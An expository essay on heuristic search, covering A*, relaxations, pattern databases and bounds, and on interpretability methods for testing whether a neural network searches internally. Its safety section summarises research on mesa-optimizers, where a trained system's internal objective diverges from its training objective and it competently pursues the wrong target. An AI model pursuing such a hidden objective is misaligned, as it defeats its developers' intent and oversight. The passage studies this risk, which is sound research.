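# Cheap proxies for expensive computations, and how to tell whether a neural network searches

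## Search, cheap proxies and the question about neural networks

In computing, search means choosing by generating alternatives, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide what to consider or do next. A route planner searches when it compares roads to a destination, and a chess program searches when it tries out moves and replies before playing one. The alternatives multiply so fast that few useful programs examine them all. Programmers therefore use cheap proxies, which are quick to compute and stand in for quantities that are slow to compute. The straight-line distance to a town can stand in for the length of the shortest road there, and a count of the pieces can stand in for the result of a chess game. A neural network can learn to play a game well even though nobody wrote a search procedure into it. Researchers want to know whether training has built such a procedure inside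 the network, and whether a cheap proxy among the network's internal numbers is evidence of one.

### How a score saves work

Suppose a player has b legal moves in every position and wants to look d moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. Each move multiplies the number of lines by b, so there are b^d lines. With b = 30 and d = 6, that is 30^6, or 729 million. A computer that checks a million lines a second needs about twelve minutes to check them all. If it stops after two moves and scores the positions it has reached, it has only 30^2 = 900 positions to score, which takes under a millisecond at the same speed. Each score replaces the 30^4 = 810,000 continuations below its position. If one score takes as long as checking a thousand lines, the saving drops from 810,000-fold to 810-fold. The score may also be wrong, and then the player may choose a worse move than the full search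 would have found.

Chess has too many possible lines of play for a computer to search them all to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) took 30 legal moves as typical, rounded the possibilities for a move and its reply to 1,000, and estimated 10^120 lines for a game of 40 moves a side. At a million lines a second, a computer would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon instead proposed an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing the game out. His example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility.

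The program chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores Black can force after these moves are +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White plays the first move. Shannon also saw that the score can mislead in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, White's score rises by nine points even if Black is about to recapture. He therefore wanted the program to play exchanges out and score only quiet positions.

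### The terms, and what describes a proxy

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For chess, Shannon included the board, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long ago a pawn moved or a capture took place, because the rules depend on all of these. An *action* turns one state into another. A *goal* is a condition for a state to meet, such as standing at the exit of a maze. The *cost* of a route is the total its actions use up, in steps, minutes or fuel. The true remaining cost from a state s to the goal is written h*(s), and a *heuristic function*, h(s), estimates it.

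In a game, a *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in a state. A *value function* gives the expected final outcome from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. The ideal value function, v*(s), gives the outcome when everyone plays perfectly. A program can use value estimates to cut a search short, as in the six-move example, and a policy to narrow the search by skipping unpromising moves.

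To describe a cheap proxy, you need to state the quantity it stands for, how long it takes to compute, and how large its error is. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows the trade-off between time and error. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two policies built to predict the move a strong human would play. One was a 13-layer neural network, which took 3 milliseconds and predicted the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions. The other used small patterns of stones, took 2 microseconds and was right 24.2% of the time. AlphaGo used the more accurate policy to decide which moves deserved attention and the other, which was 1,500 times faster, to play whole games to the end.

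A proxy can be trained to estimate one quantity and then used as an estimate of another. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that one version of the program played against itself, so it estimates who wins when that version plays both sides. Silver and colleagues used it as an estimate of v*, the outcome under perfect play, which adds a second approximation. A single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as playing out games with the strong policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

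A proxy's error depends on the states it is measured on, so an error figure means little unless those states are specified. When the same group trained a value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised results.

Occasionally a proxy is exact. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives the known rule for identifying lost positions. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses against correct play if every column contains an even number of ones. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A machine that applies this rule plays perfectly while looking only one move ahead, so perfect play is not evidence of deep search.

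Go is a harder case. Silver and colleagues took a policy network that had improved through self-play and let it choose moves with no search program attached. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. Either of two mechanisms could explain this win rate. The network might have learned a very large number of *heuristic rules*, which map features of the current position to a move without considering later positions. Or training might have produced *learned search*, a search procedure inside the network that no programmer wrote. The network itself would then be doing *look-ahead*, which is computation about future moves that helps to choose the current one.

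### What goes on in a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a Go board and the output a probability for each move. The calculation runs in stages called *layers*. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*, and one run from input to output is a *forward pass*. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the outputs on a measure chosen by programmers, who don't decide what any single weight is for.

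Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how every layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers that later layers read. Information therefore persists from layer to layer, but it only travels forward.

Search is awkward for a transformer because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, whereas an ordinary search program can repeat a loop as many times as the problem needs. NicholasKees and janus (2022) pointed out in *Searching for Search* that a transformer that applies the same evaluation at three successive stages must also learn it separately in three places, since no layer can pass its result back to itself. They took this as a reason to doubt that transformers would learn anything like the textbook algorithms. Recurrent networks are less restricted because they feed activations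 back into the same layers.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what intermediate layers contribute. For example, a network might receive a picture of a maze and answer "left" or "right" at the first junction. A researcher runs it on ten thousand mazes and records the activations a of one layer. An ordinary program computes the true distance D from the left-hand opening to the exit. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant c so that w·a + c approximates D as closely as possible, and tests the formula on new mazes. If it predicts D well, the layer contains information about the distance.

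A probe's success does not mean that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe separately, after the network is finished, and that the probe's success has no connection to the network's own output. The probe may also be detecting a different quantity that is correlated with the intended one. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a chess probe for king safety that might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. In the maze case, the probe could be detecting the overall size of the maze.

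A complicated probe may even compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the probe again on random labels. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success could be memorisation. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have found it.

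*Activation patching* intervenes in the calculation by replacing an activation with the one from a different input, to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum sentence and overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched activations carried information about the landmark. The choice of the other sentence determines what the experiment can detect. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt.

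A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the patched component may still matter. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose component C switches on only when A and B are both on, and take one run with all three on and another with all three off. Copying A's activation from the "on" run into the "off" run leaves C off, because B is still off, even though C cannot work without A. Copying in the opposite direction switches C off. If C needs only one of A and B, this second patch is the one that misses A's role, because switching A off has no effect while B stays on. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as different tests, one of whether activations are sufficient to restore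 a behaviour and the other of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

*Ablation* is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets some activations or weights to zero and observes what breaks. Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score of the correct move. Zeroing it should lower the score by 10 points, but the score may fall by only 3 because a backup component becomes active and adds 7. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. If an activation was never zero during training, zeroing it may also make the network malfunction for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. Some researchers therefore substitute the average activation.

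One can also remove only what a probe has found. For activations h and a probe direction w, the method that Barez and colleagues describe under the name amnesic probing computes

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the forward pass continue from h̃. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): the first number, which the probe was reading, is gone and the second is untouched. If the maze network now takes wrong turnings, it probably relied on the distance information, though the removal may have damaged something else as well. If it carries on as before, it may have had a second copy.

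### Why AI safety researchers ask

Much of the safety interest in learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, even though it keeps water in the bottle very reliably.

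A trained network that meets the definition is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. The base objective is the measure training uses to score the network, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search optimizes for. Programmers specify only the base objective, and training keeps any mesa-objective that happens to earn good scores.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If its objective is to reach something red, it will go to the red objects and find routes to them as well as it did in training. This kind of failure worries safety researchers more than ordinary incompetence, because a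 system that searches can work out new ways to reach the wrong target.

Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. To build a network that does x bits of searching for itself, training must spend f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives

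(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Take P = 1,000 and suppose that 10 bits of search cost 200 to build. With one situation, search lowers the total from 1,000 to 810. With a hundred, it raises the total from 10 to 18. Diverse tasks should therefore favour networks that search.

The paper calls this a toy model, and its assumption that no two situations share a useful rule favours search. The paper is ultimately concerned with networks that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and it says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Finding out whether a network searches would therefore not settle whether it is safe.

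Researchers also disagree about what should count as search. But if it means generating alternatives, evaluating them and acting on the evaluations, then saying that a network searches is a much stronger claim than saying that it computes a proxy. If a probe can read the distance to the exit from the network's activations, that is evidence, at best, of an evaluation. The network might compute that distance only for its current state and feed it into a fixed rule. Evidence of search has to include signs that the network represents options it has not taken and evaluates them, and that changing those evaluations changes its choice. Anyone judging the claim can ask which of these the experiments tested, and whether a network with only heuristic rules would have given the same results.

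## Building a proxy by dropping constraints

No road between two towns is shorter than the straight line between them, so a route planner that uses straight-line distance as its proxy may underestimate the length of a route but will never overestimate it. A program can use an optimistic proxy like this to skip many alternatives and still be guaranteed to find the best one. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), the standard algorithm for doing this.

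### A* on a small grid

A* keeps a list of *open* states, which it has reached but whose neighbours it has not yet generated. For each open state n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic function's estimate of the cost still to come. The sum estimates the cost of a whole journey through n. At every step A* takes the open state with the smallest f and *expands* it, which means that it generates the state's neighbours and adds them to the list. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

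This example uses a grid of five columns and five rows, with cells written as (column, row) and row 1 at the bottom. The start is (1,3) and the goal is (3,1). Each step goes one cell up, down, left or right and has length 1. A wall fills column 2 from row 1 to row 4, so the only way through is at the top. The heuristic h is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal. In the diagram, # marks the wall, G marks the goal, and the numbers give the order in which A* expands the cells.

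```
row 5    5    6    7    .    .
row 4    4    #    8    .    .
row 3    1    #    9    .    .
row 2    2    #   10    .    .
row 1    3    #    G    .    .
```

| Order | Cell | g | h | f | True remaining cost, h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | (1,2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (1,4) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | (1,5) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | (2,5) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
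| 7 | (3,5) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | (3,4) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | (3,3) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | (3,2) | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Goal | (3,1) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Expanding the start opens (1,2), with f = 1 + 3 = 4, and (1,4), with f = 1 + 5 = 6. A* therefore moves down to (1,2), away from the gap, and then into the corner at (1,1). The corner is two steps from the goal by Manhattan distance, but the true distance is ten because the route has to go back up the column, through the gap and down the other side. The corner has no new neighbours, so A* returns to (1,4) and continues to the top row. From there the wall is no longer in the way, so h equals h* and f stays at 8 until the goal.

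The dead end accounted for two of the ten expansions. If h were 0 everywhere, A* would have no information about where the goal is and would expand cells in order of their distance from the start. This is Dijkstra's algorithm, a form of *blind search*. It would expand 15 cells, including five in columns 4 and 5, where A* with Manhattan distance expands none.

Cells like the corner can also show whether a probe detects the true distance to the goal or only the Manhattan distance, which takes a little arithmetic on the coordinates. The two distances are equal in an open grid but differ greatly at (1,1).

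### Why A* finds the best route

A heuristic function is *admissible* if it never overestimates, meaning that h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state n. Manhattan distance is admissible on the grid because each step changes one coordinate by one, and walls never shorten the route.

With an admissible h, A* cannot stop at a route that is worse than the best. Let C* be the cost of the best route, and suppose A* is about to stop at a goal t that it has reached at a higher cost, so that g(t) > C*. Follow a best route from the start until the first state n that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest cost. A* has expanded the state before n at its lowest cost, so n is on the open list with the correct g(n). Then

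f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C* < g(t) = f(t).

The last equality holds because h is 0 at a goal. Since n has a smaller f than t, A* would have taken n first, which contradicts the assumption. Hart and colleagues also show that A* eventually stops if every edge weight is at least some fixed positive amount.

A stronger property is *consistency*. It requires h to be 0 at goals and, for every step from n to a neighbour n' with cost c(n,n'),

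h(n) ≤ c(n,n') + h(n').

A consistent h never falls by more than the length of the step taken. Adding up this inequality along a best route to the goal shows that every consistent function is admissible, but an admissible function need not be consistent. Hart and colleagues give an example in which h is 8 at one city and 1 at another city six units away. If at least 8 units remain from the first city, at least 2 must remain from the second, so the program already had enough information to raise the second estimate from 1 to 2. If h is inconsistent, A* may find a shorter route to a state it has already expanded and have to expand that state again. This can't happen when h is consistent. Hart and colleagues also proved that, when h is consistent, no algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee expands fewer states than A*, apart from ties.

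### Where the lower bounds come from

If you remove the wall from the grid, the length of the shortest route from any cell to the goal equals the Manhattan distance. The estimate for the hard problem is thus the exact answer to an easier one. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, argued that people find many heuristic functions this way, and described the general method, which is to drop some of the problem's constraints, solve the easier problem exactly, and use the cost of its solution as h.

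The easier problem is a *relaxation* of the original. Every solution to the original also solves the relaxation, so the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest original one. This makes h admissible. It is also consistent, because its values are shortest distances in the relaxed problem, and a route through a neighbour can't be shorter than the shortest route.

The eight-puzzle shows how one problem can give several heuristic functions. It has eight numbered tiles on a 3-by-3 board, and a move slides a tile into the empty square. The rule has two conditions: the destination must be empty, and it must be next to the tile. If you drop the first condition, tiles can pass over one another, and the cost of the relaxed puzzle is the sum of the tiles' Manhattan distances. If you drop both, each tile can jump straight home, and the cost is the number of misplaced tiles. One of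 Pearl's examples is the position on the left, with the goal on the right:

```
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 _ 4        8 _ 4
7 6 5        7 6 5
```

Tiles 1, 2 and 8 are out of place, so the count of misplaced tiles is 3. Tiles 1 and 2 are each one square from their goal squares and tile 8 is two squares away, so the Manhattan distance is 4, which is also the number of moves in the shortest solution. Manhattan distance is never lower than the count of misplaced tiles, and A* never needs to expand more states with Manhattan distance than with the count, apart from ties.

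Planning programs apply the same method to new problems. Each program receives a list of facts and actions. An action has preconditions, and it can make some facts true and others false. The *delete relaxation* ignores the facts that actions make false, so anything that becomes true stays true. The length of the shortest plan under this relaxation is called h+.

Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, analyze a robot with two grippers that carries n balls from one room to another. When n is even, the robot needs n pick-ups, n drops, n/2 trips there and n/2 − 1 trips back, for a total of 3n − 1 actions. In the relaxation, the robot is in both rooms at once after its first trip, and its grippers still count as empty when they are holding balls, so it needs 2n + 1 actions. For ten balls, the relaxed cost h+ is 21 and the true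 cost is 29. On some tasks that involve restacking blocks, h+ is about a quarter of the true cost.

### Why some relaxations are cheap

Dropping constraints does not always make a problem easier. Computing h+ exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In a simpler example from Pearl, letting eight-puzzle tiles also jump diagonally over one another might shorten solutions, but the program would have more moves to consider in every position.

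A relaxation can take little compute because it splits into independent problems. If tiles can pass over one another, no tile affects any other, so the program can solve eight one-tile problems, with nine squares each, instead of one puzzle with 181,440 reachable positions. Each move shifts only one tile, so adding the eight answers counts no move twice. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* generalises this idea. If you split the actions into separate groups and let each heuristic count only the actions in its own group, the sum remains admissible.

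The simple sum fails on Rubik's Cube because each twist moves four corner pieces and four edge pieces, so adding up the moves each piece needs could count the same twist eight times. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, notes that the sum has to be divided by eight, which leaves a much weaker bound.

A relaxation can also take less computation because it has fewer states. In *Hierarchical A\**, Holte, Perez and colleagues consider an open N-by-N grid where the task is to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. If you ignore the vertical coordinate, each column becomes a single state, and this reduces the number of states from N² to N. One search through those N states gives the horizontal distance to the goal from every column, which is enough here to guide A* straight along the bottom row.

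### Valtorta's limit

Suppose a relaxation has the same states as the original problem but more moves between them, and nobody has found a shortcut for solving it. The program must then search to compute each value of the heuristic h. Valtorta (1983), in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, proved that if these searches are blind, the total number of expansions is at least as large as for blind search on the original problem.

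If the program had no formula for Manhattan distance, it would have to find each value of h by blind search on the grid without the wall. It would expand all 14 cells less than four steps from the start to get h there, and the value for (1,2) would take another eight expansions. That makes 22 expansions for two values of h, while blind search would have solved the original problem with 15.

Valtorta's proof is short enough to give in outline. Blind search on the original problem expands every state n whose distance from the start, g(n), is less than C*. Suppose A* does not expand one of these states. Then on a shortest route to n there is a state m at which A* gave up, because g(m) + h(m) ≥ C*. It follows that

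h(m) ≥ C* − g(m) > g(n) − g(m).

The right-hand side is the distance from m to n. This distance is the same or shorter in the relaxed problem, so n is less than h(m) away from m there. When the program computed h(m) by blind search, it expanded every state less than h(m) away from m, including n. So every state that A* avoids in the original problem is one the program has already expanded in the relaxed problem.

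This result treats an expansion in the relaxed problem as taking as much computation as one in the original, which Valtorta acknowledges is a serious shortcoming. But a smarter search of the relaxed problem does not easily avoid the result. In *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992) considered a program that solves the relaxed problem with A*, guided by a still simpler heuristic function. They proved that, ties aside, using the simpler function directly on the original problem would do at least as well.

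Splitting the relaxed problem into independent parts gets around these theorems, but the proxy may still take too long to compute. Hansson and colleagues describe a heuristic function based on a relaxed eight-puzzle, in which a tile can move sideways only into the column with the empty square, and up or down only into the row with the empty square. The function's values are never lower than Manhattan distance, and the relaxed puzzle splits into one problem for columns and one for rows. But both problems still need a search, and the whole program took about six times as long as it did with Manhattan distance alone.

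Automating the recipe runs into the same difficulty. Prieditis's program Absolver II discovers admissible heuristic functions by transforming problem descriptions. According to Holte and colleagues, relaxation alone produced a function worth computing on only two of 13 problems. Relaxation combined with transformations that speed up solving the relaxed problem produced one on five more.

### Storing the answers in tables

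Holte and colleagues generalised Valtorta's theorem. They showed that for every state blind search must expand, A* expands either that state or the corresponding state in the relaxed problem. This saves no expansions if each original state has its own relaxed state. But if a thousand original states correspond to one relaxed state, expanding that state once can replace a thousand expansions.

Their first program, which only merged states, expanded more states than blind search on all eight problem sets, because it kept searching the same parts of the relaxed problem to compute new values of h. On a puzzle called Fool's Disk, it expanded 12,680 states on average, against 1,635 for blind search. After they changed the program to store and reuse results from earlier relaxed searches, that average fell to 1,525, and the program expanded fewer states than blind search on five of the eight sets.

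A *pattern database* takes this further by storing solutions to the relaxed problem for every state in advance. *Pattern Databases* (Culberson and Schaeffer, 1998) introduced the method on the fifteen-puzzle, the 4-by-4 version of the eight-puzzle. One of its tables records the positions of seven tiles and the empty square and treats the other eight tiles as interchangeable, which leaves 518,918,400 patterns. A program worked backwards from the goal to compute the number of moves needed to get from each pattern to the goal, and stored each number in one byte. Building the table took less than an hour on a computer with 128 processors.

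When the search program later reaches a position, it looks up the pattern and uses the stored number as h. The number is a lower bound because any full solution must also bring these seven tiles home. It is often higher than Manhattan distance because it includes the moves needed to get other tiles out of the way. For one test position, Manhattan distance was 28 and the best bound from the table was 38.

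Across 100 test positions, the search with Manhattan distance visited 36.3 billion positions. Combining half of this table with half of a second one cut the total to 35 million, a 1,038-fold reduction, but the program ran only about six times faster because it generated as many as 26 patterns for each position it evaluated. A version that did fewer lookups searched more positions but ran 12 times faster than the search with Manhattan distance.

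Korf used the method to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 reachable states, but its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements. Korf stored the number of twists needed to solve each of these in a table, and built two smaller tables for six edge pieces each. The three tables took about an hour to build and 82 megabytes to store. A single twist can bring the pieces in all three tables closer to solved, so adding the tables' values could overestimate the number of twists needed. The program used the largest of the three values instead.

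Korf estimated that a search to a depth of 18 moves would take more than 250 years with the Manhattan distance of the edge pieces, but less than four weeks with the tables. The program solved all ten cubes he tried, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18.

Whether a table saves computation overall depends on how many searches use it. Korf's tables held 173 million entries in total, and solving an average cube with them still generated 353 billion states, so building them took little computation compared with solving even one cube. For the fifteen-puzzle, one table had 519 million entries, while solving an average test position with Manhattan distance alone took a search of 363 million positions, so the table is worth building only if the program will solve many puzzles with the same goal.

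Memory is another limit. Korf conjectured that the number of states a search generates is roughly the number of states in the problem divided by the number of table entries. For his cubes this predicts 250 billion, and he measured 353 billion. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables for Rubik's Cube and found that the relationship still held. Holte examined how this relationship limits pattern databases on larger problems. If one puzzle has a thousand times as many states as another, the program needs a thousand times as much memory to solve it in the same time.

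### What a bound allows a program to discard

The same kind of proxy works for optimization problems that don't involve a route. In *branch and bound*, a program divides the possible solutions into groups, called branches, and uses a relaxation to find a limit on how good any solution in a branch could be. The program discards a branch if its limit is no better than a solution already found.

Suppose you can carry 10 kg and want to pack the most valuable combination of these four items:

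| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 kg | 50 | 10 |
| B | 4 kg | 36 | 9 |
| C | 3 kg | 24 | 8 |
| D | 5 kg | 25 | 5 |

This is a small *knapsack problem*. You can't pack part of an item, and there are 16 subsets to consider. The relaxation lets you cut items up, which makes the problem easy to solve. You pack the items in descending order of value per kilogram and cut the last one to fit. With all four items available, this gives A, B and 1 kg of C, worth 50 + 36 + 8 = 94, so no packing of whole items can be worth more than 94. The optimistic bound is an upper bound because the aim is now to maximize value.

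The program first packs A and B, which together weigh 9 kg and are worth 86. Nothing else fits. In the branch without A, the relaxed solution is B, C and 3 kg of D, worth 36 + 24 + 15 = 75. None of the eight subsets without A can be worth more than that, so the program discards them all without evaluating any. Packings with A but without B can be worth at most 50 + 24 + 10 = 84, so the program discards those too. A and B are therefore the best choice.

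The bound was enough to rule out the branch without A, even though it was inaccurate. The best real packing in that branch is B and D, worth 61, so the bound of 75 was 14 too high. An ordinary estimate might be more accurate on average, but if it were sometimes 15 too low, a branch estimated at 75 could contain a packing worth 90. The program could reasonably leave that branch until later, but it couldn't discard it and still be certain of finding the best packing.

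Bounds let a program prove that a solution does not exist. Korf's program searched for solutions under a limit on the number of moves, and abandoned a sequence as soon as the number of moves already made plus the bound from the tables exceeded the limit. When a complete search with a limit of 17 found nothing, the cube could not be solved in 17 moves or fewer. Counting the pieces in chess can't support such a proof, because a program that rejects every move that loses a queen will sometimes reject a winning sacrifice.

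Testing cannot prove that a function is a bound. Checking admissibility directly would require comparing h(n) with h*(n) in every state, and h* is too slow to compute. Pearl points out that people are still certain that Manhattan distance is admissible in the eight-puzzle. They know this because it counts the moves needed if tiles could pass over one another, which is never more than the number needed when they can't. A network trained to predict distances comes with no such argument, even if it has never overestimated in a million tests.

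A bound also has to be reasonably close to the true value to save much work, but *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) shows that in some planning problems A* still expands exponentially many states when the bound is off by only one step.

Giving up the guarantee of finding the shortest route is sometimes worthwhile. Hart and colleagues discuss a road map on which the goal is x units away in one direction and y in the other. The straight-line distance is √(x² + y²), so for x = 3 and y = 4 it is 5. If square roots take too long, the program can use (x + y)/2, which is 3.5 here. This is still a lower bound, but a weaker one, so A* may expand more cities. The program can also use x + y, which is 7. Roads usually wind enough that A* still finds the shortest route, often with fewer expansions. But if a straight road leads to the goal, 7 is an overestimate and A* may miss that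 road. On the grid, x + y was a lower bound because no step is diagonal.

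## Measuring how much search a proxy saves

If a heuristic function h gave the true distance to the goal from every state, A* could go straight there. Early proofs supported the idea that a nearly correct function would be nearly as good. In 1977 Pohl proved that if h is always within a fixed number of steps of the true distance, the number of states A* expands grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. Gaschnig let the error grow with the logarithm of the distance and found that the number of expansions was still polynomial. Pearl showed that much the same limits hold on average as in the worst case.

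These results assume that there is only one goal and that no two routes lead to the same state. To see why that helps, suppose every move can be undone. If A* goes k steps down a side branch, it can reach the goal only by going back up the branch, so a route through that state is 2k steps longer than the solution. If h is c steps too low there, f is C* + 2k − c, where C* is the cost of the solution. A* has to expand the state only if f is below C*, which means 2k < c. With an error of 3, it never has to go more than one step off the solution path. If the solution has 100 steps and two side branches leave each state on it, A* expands about 300 states, however large the rest of the tree is.

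### An error of one step

Most planning problems break both assumptions. Helmert and Röger asked what happens then, and gave A* a better heuristic function than anyone is likely to have. Its value is the true remaining cost minus a small constant c, or 0 if that would be negative:

(h* − c)(s) = max(h*(s) − c, 0).

They then counted the states with g(s) + (h* − c)(s) < C*. A* has to expand all of these before it can stop, because each might lie on a plan with cost below C*. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out states where the sum equals C*.

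One of their problems is Gripper, the ball-carrying robot task from the previous section. For n balls, the number of reachable states is

S = 2 × (2^n + 2n × 2^(n−1) + n(n − 1) × 2^(n−2)).

The three terms count the states with no balls, one ball and two balls in the grippers, and the factor of 2 accounts for the robot's two possible positions. For four balls, this gives 2 × (16 + 64 + 48) = 256 states. By the theorem, when n is even, A* must expand at least S/2 − 3 states if the error is 1 or 2, and at least S − 2n − 2 if it is 3 or more. With four balls, A* must therefore expand at least 125 of the 256 states for an error of 1, and at least 246 for an error of 3.

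The shortest plan for four balls takes 11 actions. Every state on a shortest plan has g + h* = 11, so an error of 1 lowers its f to 10, and A* must expand it. Many states are on a shortest plan because the robot can carry the balls in any order and in any pairs. If you count carried balls as being in the robot's room, 128 of the 256 states have an even number of balls in each room. All of these are on a shortest plan except the two in which the robot is in one room and all the balls are in the other. That leaves 125 states, not counting the goal, which A* doesn't need to expand. The states with an odd number of balls in each room are on plans of 13 actions, so an error of 3 lowers their f to 10 as well.

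With 16 balls, out of 10,092,544 states, A* must expand 5,046,269 if the heuristic's error is 1 and 10,092,510 if it is 3. With an error of 3, A* has practically no advantage over blind search. Real heuristic functions are much less accurate. For example, the relaxed cost h+ is already 8 actions too low at the start of the ten-ball problem.

Blocksworld, a problem about restacking blocks, shows the same effect. The task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom and leave the others in order. The robot must set blocks aside and then put them back, and it can divide them among temporary piles in any way without lengthening the plan. There are 678,570 ways to divide eleven blocks into piles. For a tower of 14 blocks, A* must expand 2,605,384 states even if the error is only 1. This is a constructed case, and the growth is less clear on tasks from planning competitions. One competition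 task with nine blocks required 411 expansions with an error of 1 and 21,135 with an error of 5.

How much an accurate proxy saves therefore depends on how many good solutions the problem has. Dinh, Russell and Su (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, put this into a formula for search trees. Suppose each state has d successors, the shortest solution has k steps, and an admissible h is too low by at most a fraction ε of the true cost. Then A* expands at most

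2d^(εk) + kN

states, where N is the number of solutions shorter than (1 + ε)k. For d = 2, k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 64. If there is only one such solution, the second term is 50 and the total is 114. If there are a million, the bound is about 50 million. That is still far below the roughly 10^15 states that blind search would face in such a tree, so the proxy can be very valuable and yet leave a lot of searching to do.

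Helmert and Röger conclude that, past a certain point, improving the heuristic function is mostly wasted effort and programmers should change the search instead. For example, if a Gripper program treats the balls as interchangeable, and the two grippers too, the 16-ball problem has only 96 distinct states. They also cite a program for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It solved 5 of 90 standard levels with its basic search and 57 after its programmers added techniques specific to the puzzle.

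### When the order matters more than the error

A* does most of its work to prove that no shorter route exists. Programs that don't need the proof often use *greedy search*, which always expands the open state with the smallest h and ignores the distance already travelled. Its choices depend only on how h orders the states. Suppose two states are really 10 and 12 steps from the goal. Estimates of 1 and 1.2 are 90% too low, but greedy search still picks the closer state. It would pick the farther one if the estimates were 10 and 9, even though these are much more accurate. The first pair would be nearly useless to A*, because such small values rarely raise f enough to rule out any states. *Steps Towards a Science of Heuristic Search* (Wilt, 2014) describes this as the difference between showing that states are far from the goal and identifying the ones near it.

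A change that helps one algorithm can therefore hurt the other. Wilt and Ruml (2016), in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 12 disks and four pegs. One heuristic function looked up the number of moves needed for the eight largest disks, and the other added the number needed for the four smallest. These are the average numbers of expansions over 51 problems:

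| Heuristic function | A* | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest disks only | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| Eight largest plus four smallest | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

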